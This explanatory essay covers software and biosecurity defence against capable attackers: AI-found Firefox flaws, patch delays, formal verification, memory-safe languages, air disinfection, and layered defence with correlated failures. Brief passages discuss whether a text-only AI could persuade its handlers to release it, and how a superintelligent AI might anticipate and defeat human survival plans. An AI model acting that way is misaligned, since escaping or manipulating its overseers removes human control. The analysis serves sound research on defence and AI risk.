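Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the rest of the 423. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other AI models and a third with methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla describes one flaw that had been in the browser for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Both were present throughout the period that Shi and colleagues' Firefox study covered, 2011 to 2020, but no count of reported flaws could have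 included them.

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla argues that zero-days in well-structured software will eventually come to an end because defenders will find the flaws first. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers start to use before the developers know about it.

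That argument holds only if the number of defects is finite. It is finite for any one version of a program, but it can still be very large, and Firefox's developers change the program all the time.

### How serious were the flaws?

Some observers doubted that the 271 flaws mattered much. Software makers usually give a serious vulnerability a public identifier, called a CVE. The notice for Firefox 150 listed only 41 CVEs, three of which credited Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably less severe or didn't qualify for a CVE.

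Mozilla's later explanation mostly answers this. Mozilla groups flaws found by its own staff under shared identifiers, and three of those identifiers covered 316 flaws in total. The three identifiers that credited Claude belonged to an earlier batch from Anthropic. Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw.

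Mozilla rates a flaw high when it causes a dangerous kind of crash, generally without checking whether a working attack is possible. It has good reason to, since fixing a harmless flaw is safer than spending days proving that it is harmless. But a high rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have used the flaw to take over a computer. Firefox also runs web pages inside a *sandbox*, a walled-off process with few powers, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to do real damage. Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws a real attacker could have used.

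### What the jump from 22 to 271 means

The two searches differed in method as well as model, so comparing their figures doesn't measure how much better Mythos is than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's team ran the first search and sent its results to Mozilla. Mozilla then built its own system, in which the AI writes and runs tests to check suspected flaws, and ran many copies in parallel, each assigned a particular file. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many more unknown flaws. Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and its own better methods.

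Which of the two deserves more credit doesn't much matter for the question of depletion. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 flaws in every month of 2025. Anyone studying those figures could reasonably have concluded that the supply was steady, but could not have known that a better search could find several hundred more. The rate of discovery depends on the finder's ability as well as the number of flaws left, so a low rate may only mean that the current finder has nearly run out of flaws it can recognise.

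Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. A stronger model might find flaws that Mythos could not recognise. But some of the flaws the stronger model found would probably be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, so a new batch would not by itself prove that Mythos had missed them.

Defenders also have reason for encouragement. All 423 flaws are gone from the current version, so an attacker who relied on one has to find another. If attackers have nothing better than Mythos, a thorough search with Mythos may leave them few flaws to exploit. Mozilla also said, according to SecurityWeek, that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. The AI's advantage was apparently that it could keep searching at low cost, and defenders can pay for more searching.

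The same remark limits what we can learn from Firefox about a superintelligence. If people could have found all of these flaws, we can infer little from them about flaws that no human could recognise, which are the ones that would matter most. Even if the strongest finder used so far can find no more flaws, a stronger one might.

### Adding flaws while removing them

The stock also grows whenever developers write new code. Suppose they add r new flaws a month and find and fix a fraction f of the stock each month. The stock settles where additions and removals balance:

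long-run stock = r / f

If a program gains 20 new flaws a month and developers fix 5% of its existing flaws each month, the total settles at about 400. If AI raises that share to 50%, the total falls to about 40. Even if a monthly search caught every flaw, up to 20 new ones would accumulate before the next search.

Searching before release would avoid that. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as developers make it, so that flaws the AI can recognise are caught before they reach users. This might eventually leave almost no flaws that AI of that strength can find, which no amount of searching after release could achieve while developers keep adding code. However, AI also lets developers write code faster, so r may rise along with f.

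### Getting the fix onto computers

After Mozilla publishes a fix, the flaw remains on every device that hasn't installed it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. One reader commented below his post that they had just noticed Firefox on their phone was out of date. The update notes had listed only "behind-the-scenes" improvements.

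The first delay is in writing the fix. Ozment found 14 flaws that more than one person had reported. Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to release patches for them after the first report it received, with a median of about 110 days. OpenBSD's developers claimed that they could usually code and release a proper fix in about an hour. Microsoft has far more customers whose systems a hasty change might break, so some of its delay was reasonable. But other people found the same flaws during those months, and some of those people could have been attackers.

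The second delay is in installing the fix. Rescorla noted that many machines were still vulnerable months after a flaw became public. Automatic updates have shortened this delay since 2004, particularly for browsers, but factories, hospitals and older devices are often harder to update. If a million computers have a flaw and half of the remaining ones install the fix each month, more than 15,000 are still vulnerable after six months. By then, an attacker who wants one particular computer has probably lost the chance, but an attacker who can use any vulnerable computer still has thousands to choose from.

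A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Rescorla mentions persistent rumours that attackers did this. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This secrecy gives users time to update when an attacker needs weeks to understand a change. An adversary that could read hundreds of changes in an afternoon and write a working attack for each serious flaw could attack the slowest users almost immediately.

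Fixing a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it, either. A hidden adversary that got in before April could have installed a backdoor by the time Mozilla fixed the flaw.

### When both sides search harder

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for software flaws. The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, more investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low, but favours the defender once it is high enough.

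The flaw-finding model shows how this can happen. If both sides find each flaw with the same probability s, still independently, the attacker expects to have V × s × (1 − s) usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90 | Almost 100% |
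| 99% | 9.9 | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides find few of the flaws, the defender misses most of what the attacker finds, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Once both sides find more than half, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, and further improvement helps the defender. If AI raised the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50%, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses would nearly triple, and would fall only as both sides improved further. Nobody knows what share of the flaws in real software each side finds, though the Firefox results suggest that defenders were finding far less than 99% before 2026.

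For ordinary crime, the middle column matters most, because an attacker with ten usable flaws can probably do less damage than one with 250, and the defender can replace the losses. For a catastrophe that a single break-in could cause, the last column matters most, and it barely changes until both sides find more than 99% of the flaws. Defenders could therefore be doing well by the usual measures of computer security and still be far from robust. If the attacker must combine several flaws, the defender's position is better than the table shows.

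The table also assumes that the two sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker found every flaw and the defender found 90% of them, the attacker could use 100 instead of 90. That difference looks small because the model treats every flaw as one that both sides could recognise. If the attacker could also exploit a thousand flaws of a kind the defender had never thought of, it would have about 1,100 to use.

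*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies spend money on defence. Mozilla did, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A small water company running software that its supplier no longer maintains has nobody to do this work. If the software has 1,000 flaws and none are fixed, attackers who go from finding 10% of them to finding 99% can use 990 instead of 100. The company never reaches the stage at which more searching helps the defender.

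Mozilla's search also produced evidence for changing a program's design instead of fixing its flaws one at a time. Researchers had reported several ways of escaping Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which a web page's programs build their objects. Mozilla responded by making the most privileged part of the browser freeze its prototypes by default. When its staff later read the records of the AI's searches, they found that the AI had tried this kind of escape many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped it.

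## Can whole classes of attack be closed at once?

Fixing each of Firefox's 423 flaws stopped only the attacks that used that flaw. But freezing its prototypes stopped every escape through a tampered prototype, including ones nobody has thought of, because all such escapes need a prototype that a web page can alter. A measure that blocks every attack of one kind is a *class-level defence*.

To close a whole class of attack, defenders look for a condition that every attack in the class needs, and remove it. A shop that stops accepting cash doesn't need to know all the ways a thief might open the till. It is still exposed to card fraud, though, so the value of this kind of defense depends largely on how large the class is and what falls outside it.

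### How a memory error lets an attacker in

The best-documented example comes from software. A running program keeps its data in numbered slots in the computer's memory. Suppose a program written in C, an old language that much of the world's basic software still uses, sets aside 16 slots for a user's name. C doesn't check whether the name fits. If an attacker types 40 characters, the program may copy all 40, and the last 24 will overwrite whatever was stored next to the name. That might include the address of the instruction the program should run next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the computer run their own instructions.

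Programmers call this a buffer overflow. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes researchers who recorded a song that played normally on a PC but caused an overflow in a car's CD player and let them run their own code there. Memory errors can also leak data. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 came from one missing length check in a widely used encryption library and let attackers read secret keys without leaving a trace.

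A programmer can fix each such error by adding the missing check. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, adds the check everywhere. If a program tries to write to the 17th slot of a 16-slot space, the check stops it. Rust's compiler also rejects code that could keep using memory the program has already given up. Even an attacker who understands the program perfectly can't find an input that avoids the check. The attacker might still be able to crash the program, but that is usually much less harmful than taking it over.

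### Android's memory flaws, 2019 to 2025

Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new parts of Android, while leaving most of the old code alone. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (Dark Reading, 2024), so the share did not fall merely because people found more flaws of other kinds.

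This is surprising, because most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are depleted exponentially as code ages. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes found in open-source software, the factor is 3.4. Either way, new code contains a disproportionate share of the flaws, so changing the language of new code prevents most new flaws. In the earlier formula for the long-run stock of flaws, r / f, patching raises f, whereas a memory-safe language brings r close to zero for one class of flaw.

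Google was assessing its own strategy, and it also made its older code safer during these years, so the new languages may not account for the whole fall. It is still much larger and steadier than anything the studies of patching found.

The protection has a small gap. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections that programmers mark "unsafe", where they take over some of the checking, for example to control hardware directly. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory flaw in roughly five million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The figure for Rust is probably too low, because people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if they have found only 1% of the memory flaws in the Rust code, the true rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for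 C and C++.

If the shares and the counts refer to the same set of reports, Android's flaws other than memory errors rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, while the total roughly halved, from 293 to 150. If an attacker had a 1% chance of being able to use each flaw, the chance of having at least one usable flaw would fall from about 95% to 78%. The real improvement is probably larger, because Google says memory errors tend to be more severe and easier to exploit remotely. But removing most of the largest class of flaw still leaves a capable attacker with a good chance of success.

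### Proving that code is correct

*Formal verification* covers a much larger class, namely every way a program's code could depart from its specification. A specification is an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. Engineers construct a proof, which a computer checks, that the code does this for every possible input. Testing can't achieve the same thing, because a routine that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, too many to try.

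The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. According to Fisher and colleagues, it has about 10,000 lines of C and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the program took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that the proofs guarantee that no component of a properly configured system can gain more authority than the system's policy allows, and that none can alter data or read another component's data without permission.

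DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested such software on vehicles in a programme called HACMS. It first hired professional hackers, known as a red team, who spent six weeks trying to break into ordinary versions of the vehicles. The hackers found serious flaws in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was memory-safe and that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and failed to break in.

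For the next test, the engineers added a camera application running on Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system, and used seL4 to separate it from the flight software. They made similar changes to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The red team started with full control of the Linux section. In one test they destroyed the quadcopter's camera application during a flight, but they could neither escape the Linux section nor disrupt the flight. In February 2017, Little Bird was attacked in flight with a safety pilot on board, who never had to touch the controls. Gernot (2021), writing on seL4's mailing list, reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed against the quadcopter.

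These results show that verification can work on real machines, but they are weak evidence about how well it would hold up against a superintelligence. The attackers were human, each evaluation was short, and DARPA had ruled out physical access, attacks on the hardware and radio jamming.

The proofs are better evidence than the tests because a proof about every possible input also covers the inputs that only a superintelligence would think of. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, therefore argues that the security of a formally secure system doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. This is probably the best reason to think some patches could hold against a far more capable adversary.

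Formal verification also takes a lot of labor. At 11 person-years for every 10,000 lines, proving Android's five million lines of Rust correct would take about 5,500 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They recommend verifying only the parts that the security of everything else depends on, as DARPA's engineers did with the kernel.

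### Where a proof stops

A proof holds only if its assumptions do. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). None were in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers coordinate, where unverified systems often have bugs.

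Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to its network and disks. For example, one server was written as if a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in the specifications, so the engineers had proved that the code met incorrect requirements.

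The three systems were research prototypes, and widely used products might have fewer bugs. But the location of the bugs matters more than their number. The code where they occurred ran to only a few hundred lines per system, little enough to test thoroughly, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16. A capable attacker would also learn from this result and concentrate on those lines.

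Other assumptions are harder to check. Peterson and colleagues point out that a chip might contain a trap door added during manufacture, and no proof about software can reveal it. The confidentiality proof for seL4 leaves out timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

People can also be a weak point. The proof that a helicopter accepts only authenticated commands doesn't help if someone deceives the operator who holds the credentials. Peterson and colleagues doubt that an AI limited to text could persuade its handlers to release it, because they don't believe people are that gullible. That seems too confident, given how attached many users became to GPT-4o.

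### Could engineers prove that an AI is safe?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof from small programs to the world in which an AI acts. They argue that only this approach can guarantee safe, controlled AI at or beyond the human level. Engineers would model physical, digital and social systems mathematically and define limits on what may happen in them. Before acting, an AI would have to supply a proof that its action stayed within those limits. Nobody would need to understand how the AI reasoned, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

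In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary. He wants the harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break.

His critics mostly accept that proofs are valuable for software, but doubt that anyone can describe the rest of the world precisely enough to prove things about it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

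Biology is even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for proofs that a DNA synthesiser won't produce anything harmful. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

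*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe advanced AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. An AI that understood physics better than its designers might notice before they did that the proof no longer applied.

One reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that it argues against a stronger proposal than the one actually being made. Some advocates ask for narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Supporters also respond that if nobody can prove a system safe, a powerful enough attacker will probably find a way to break it.

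The narrower guarantees are much more realistic, but they lose most of the proposal's appeal. A synthesiser that provably can't make smallpox would be a perfect patch for that hazard and do nothing about a pathogen that isn't on the list. A proof that the machine can't make anything dangerous would close the whole class, but it would require the model of human biology that nobody has. The supporters' last point may well be true, and it is a reason to worry about unproven systems, but it doesn't make the missing proofs easier to produce.

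Proofs work best where engineers designed every part of the system and can state exactly what it should do, which is nearly true of computers but not of cells, markets or people.

### Defences against any pathogen

Biological defences can protect against a whole class of threats without a proof. An airborne pathogen that DNA screening misses still has to travel through the air from one person to another.

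A filter catches particles because of their size and movement, whatever they contain. HEPA filters, the kind hospitals use, remove at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which are among the hardest to catch. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes floating in a room. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them at the air near the ceiling. Newer far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they may be safe to shine directly on people.

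Epidemiologists estimate the effect of cleaner air with the Wells–Riley equation:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−I × q × p × t / Q)

I is the number of infectious people in the room, q the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p the rate at which a healthy person breathes, t the time spent there, and Q the supply of clean air. Quadrupling Q cuts a visitor's chance of infection from 50% to about 16%, and this works without identifying the pathogen. But if an attacker made the pathogen ten times as infectious, the chance would rise to about 82% even with the extra clean air. This protection therefore depends on the attacker's ability, unlike the security a proof provides.

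Trials suggest that ultraviolet lamps can disinfect the air in a room, but that people still catch diseases elsewhere. In a hospital in Lima, Peru, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% became infected when the air was untreated, but fewer than 10% did when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. In schools near Philadelphia in 1941, far fewer children caught measles where classrooms had ultraviolet lamps. Later school trials were less successful, apparently because children also met on buses and elsewhere outside school. A recent Canadian trial of far-UVC in the shared areas of care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections.

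Untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing instead provides warning. A standard laboratory test looks for one known pathogen, but this method reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a patient's lung fluid, so it can reveal a virus nobody has seen before. Chinese laboratories identified the Covid-19 virus this way. The method detects a pathogen only if the sample contains enough of its genetic material, and the warning protects people only if they respond to it.

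Air filtration, germicidal lamps and sewage monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens are all still far from universal in 2026. Hospitals filter the air in operating theatres and some isolation rooms, but few homes, schools or offices have comparable filtration or germicidal lamps. Most sewage monitoring still tests for particular pathogens.

Even with complete coverage, clean air would do little against diseases that spread through food, water, insects, sex or touch, or against an attack on crops. Filters would catch mirror bacteria, which are among the worst pathogens that biologists have proposed, as easily as ordinary bacteria. But a warning system that seems able to detect any pathogen would miss them if it used standard sequencing, which relies on natural enzymes that can't read mirror-image DNA.

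### Does safety against a greater threat cover a lesser one?

Peterson and colleagues start instead with the most advanced threats. They expect advanced nanotechnology to make it possible to build many kinds of machine molecule by molecule. Biotechnology already does this, but only with machines similar to those in nature. A world safe against a nanotechnology attack would therefore be safe against a biological one. By the same reasoning, a world safe against advanced AI would be safe against cyberattacks, because an AI could carry out any cyberattack that people can.

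The argument works because the more capable attacker has all the weaker one's methods and more. Suppose human hackers have 40 methods, and an AI has the same 40 plus another 60. A defence that blocks all 100 stops both, but one that blocks only the humans' 40 leaves the AI with 60. So a society that had defeated every human hacker and bioterrorist might still be vulnerable to a superintelligence.

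A world that is safe from a superintelligence is also safe from human hackers only if it is safe because it blocks the attacker's methods. If governments prevented anyone from building a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, the world would be safe from superintelligence, but human hackers would still have all 40 of their methods. The hackers would also keep those methods if an AI had the means to attack but chose not to.

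A defense that keeps out criminals won't necessarily keep out a superintelligence, but formal proofs are a partial exception. If engineers prove a kernel secure to stop criminals, it will also stop a superintelligence, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Peterson and colleagues rely on this when they argue that people could secure computers before advanced AI arrives.

### Why secure foundations didn't spread

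According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966. On most computers, a program can do nearly everything its user can do, so a flaw in a card game might expose the user's private letters. In a capability system, a program can use only the files and devices for which it holds an unforgeable token. A flaw in the card game would expose only what the game needs to run. The seL4 kernel uses this design.

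The main obstacle is that software worth trillions of dollars already runs on insecure foundations. A new foundation is of little use until somebody rewrites the programs people want so that they run on it. Buyers also dislike even small drawbacks. Peterson and colleagues say that a security mechanism that costs 3% more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to spread. Fisher and colleagues report that programs built with CompCert, a verified tool for translating C into machine code, run 7% to 12% slower than programs built with a standard tool at its usual settings.

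Software companies also have little incentive to close whole classes of attack. A young company is more likely to fail because nobody wants its product than because somebody hacks it, and hackers mostly attack larger companies. By the time it is large enough to be a likely target, it can afford to manage the damage without rebuilding its software. Peterson and colleagues expect that even after a major attack, frightened organisations will spend more on familiar methods that don't work, because unfamiliar ones look too risky in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues add that software companies seldom have to pay for the harm their flaws cause, and that verification might become a good investment if they did.

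Peterson and colleagues thought the existing arrangement survived only because attacks were still fairly unsophisticated. They expected software that finds new flaws on its own during an attack to arrive before human-level AI. The AI search of Firefox in 2026 showed that automated searching for flaws is now practical.

They propose letting secure systems grow alongside insecure ones until the secure systems can replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. They hoped that cryptocurrency platforms would be a starting point, because thieves attack them constantly and victims can't easily recover their money. The Bitcoin and Ethereum platforms held up well, but The DAO, a badly written program on Ethereum, lost about $60 million.

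Android is a more encouraging example. Google didn't rewrite the old code, and using Rust, a safer language, saved effort. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than similar C++ changes, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ ones. Google could therefore justify the switch without waiting for a disaster.

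Few other defences against a whole class of attack repay the buyer so directly. For example, the owner of an office building has to buy the air filters, but most of the benefit goes to the people who work there and everyone they would otherwise have infected.

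## Do several imperfect layers add up to strong protection?

None of the defences described so far stops every attack. DNA suppliers miss some dangerous orders, air filters don't stop a disease that spreads by touch, and a proof about a helicopter's software doesn't prevent someone from deceiving its operator. Defenders therefore often use several imperfect measures in sequence, so that an attack must get past all of them. This is *layered defence*, which engineers also call defence in depth.

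The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, or weaknesses, but the next slice will usually stop whatever gets through. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, for example, the patient is harmed only if the pharmacist and the nurse both miss the mistake. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's model open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up. Some holes are errors by frontline workers, while others, called latent failures, come from poor management decisions or flawed designs, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains.

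Reason's model describes accidents, but an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance. A burglar can wait for a night when the guard is ill and the alarm is under repair. Latent failures are especially useful to an attacker because they often last long enough to be found. One bad decision, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can also leave a hole in every layer.

### What the arithmetic assumes

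If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that if ten layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in ten billion gets through all of them. But they add that if all ten layers fail in exactly the same circumstances, they protect no better than a single layer, and one attack in ten still gets through.

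Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. A *common-cause failure* is a single cause that defeats several layers at once, such as a power cut that disables a building's electric locks, cameras and alarms. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from one cause that affects every layer. That cause lets through 1% of attacks however many layers there are, so the chance of getting past n layers is roughly

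0.01 + 0.09^n

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if no failures share a cause | If a tenth share a cause | If all share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

With three layers, a small amount of shared failure lets about ten times as many attacks through. Adding seven more layers hardly helps, but if the shared cause were removed, only about 1 in 1,400 attacks would get through.

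The number of attempts also matters. An attacker with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. At 1 in 100, about 100 attempts give the same chance. These figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker and that each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others. Repeating a method that the layers always stop would achieve nothing, so the attacker would need many different methods, which a highly capable adversary might well have.

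### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the idea to the largest risks. Their first layer is prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting. The second is response, which stops it from reaching a global scale, and the third is resilience, which allows some people to survive and rebuild even then. The chance that a given risk causes extinction is

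p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so defenders should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global from the moment of impact, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on reducing g. For most other risks, the first efforts in each layer tend to achieve the most, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should cover all three layers.

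Unlike the earlier calculation, this formula holds even when the layers' failures aren't independent, because g and e are the chances of failure *given* that the earlier layers have already failed. These chances are hard to estimate when the threat is an attacker, because the attackers who get past the first layer are not typical.

Suppose 99% of attackers are ordinary and have a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, while the other 1% are highly capable and have a 90% chance. About 1 in 120 attackers would get past all three. The first layer lets through 10.8% of attackers, and assuming the same rate for the other two would give an estimate of only about 1 in 800. But the second layer lets through 17% of the attackers who reach it and the third lets through 46%, because the earlier layers stop mostly ordinary attackers. Nearly nine-tenths of those who get past all three are highly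 capable.

Three layers can be unrelated in design and still fail together, because the attacker's ability is a common cause of failure. In tests with ordinary attackers, each layer would stop 90% of attacks, so testers would expect only 1 in 1,000 to get through all three, even though a highly capable attacker would get through 73% of the time.

Resilience may be the layer that a deliberate attacker weakens most. In an ordinary catastrophe, some people might survive because they happen to be on a submarine or a remote island. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone trying to kill everyone, possibly an AI, could anticipate survival plans and act against them. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and other disasters, and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best, but it would still need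 trade and cooperation with other countries. An attacker able to cause two kinds of disaster could choose a pair that leaves few places safe.

Damage to one layer can also weaken another, which the paper that gives the formula acknowledges it does not model. Its example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion meant that aircraft could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The terrorists presumably didn't intend the collision, but a more capable attacker could plan such a sequence.

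### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known experiment on whether separate safeguards fail independently comes from software. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of an important program. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give, so a mistake in one version does no harm. This would be extremely reliable if different programmers made different mistakes.

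In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

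Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one lecturer's teaching. Even the programmer with the most relevant professional experience made several of the same mistakes as others. Some parts of the problem were probably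 hard for everyone.

A second program still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while both programs in a pair failed on about 13, averaged over every possible pair. Joint failure was therefore about 54 times rarer than failure of a single program, though it would have been about 1,900 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) make a similar point about engineering in general. They say that a backup rarely fails independently of the part it backs up, for example because both are exposed to the same loads, but that adding one usually still makes the system less likely to fail.

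Knight and Leveson used students and one small program, and they warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. But the gap between 127 and 1,255 is far too large to be chance, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that working separately doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

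Defenders also cannot rely on measurement to show that their layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because there were more than a thousand of them. Nobody will ever collect a sample that large for layers meant to keep catastrophes rarer than one in a thousand years.

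The random test cases also make the programs look more reliable than they would be under attack. An attacker who knew the two cases on which eight programs failed would use only those, and a three-version system built from any three of the eight would fail both times.

Interest in the method has returned because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one AI model writes all the versions, they may all get the same part of the problem wrong.

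### When another layer makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his three reasons at length.

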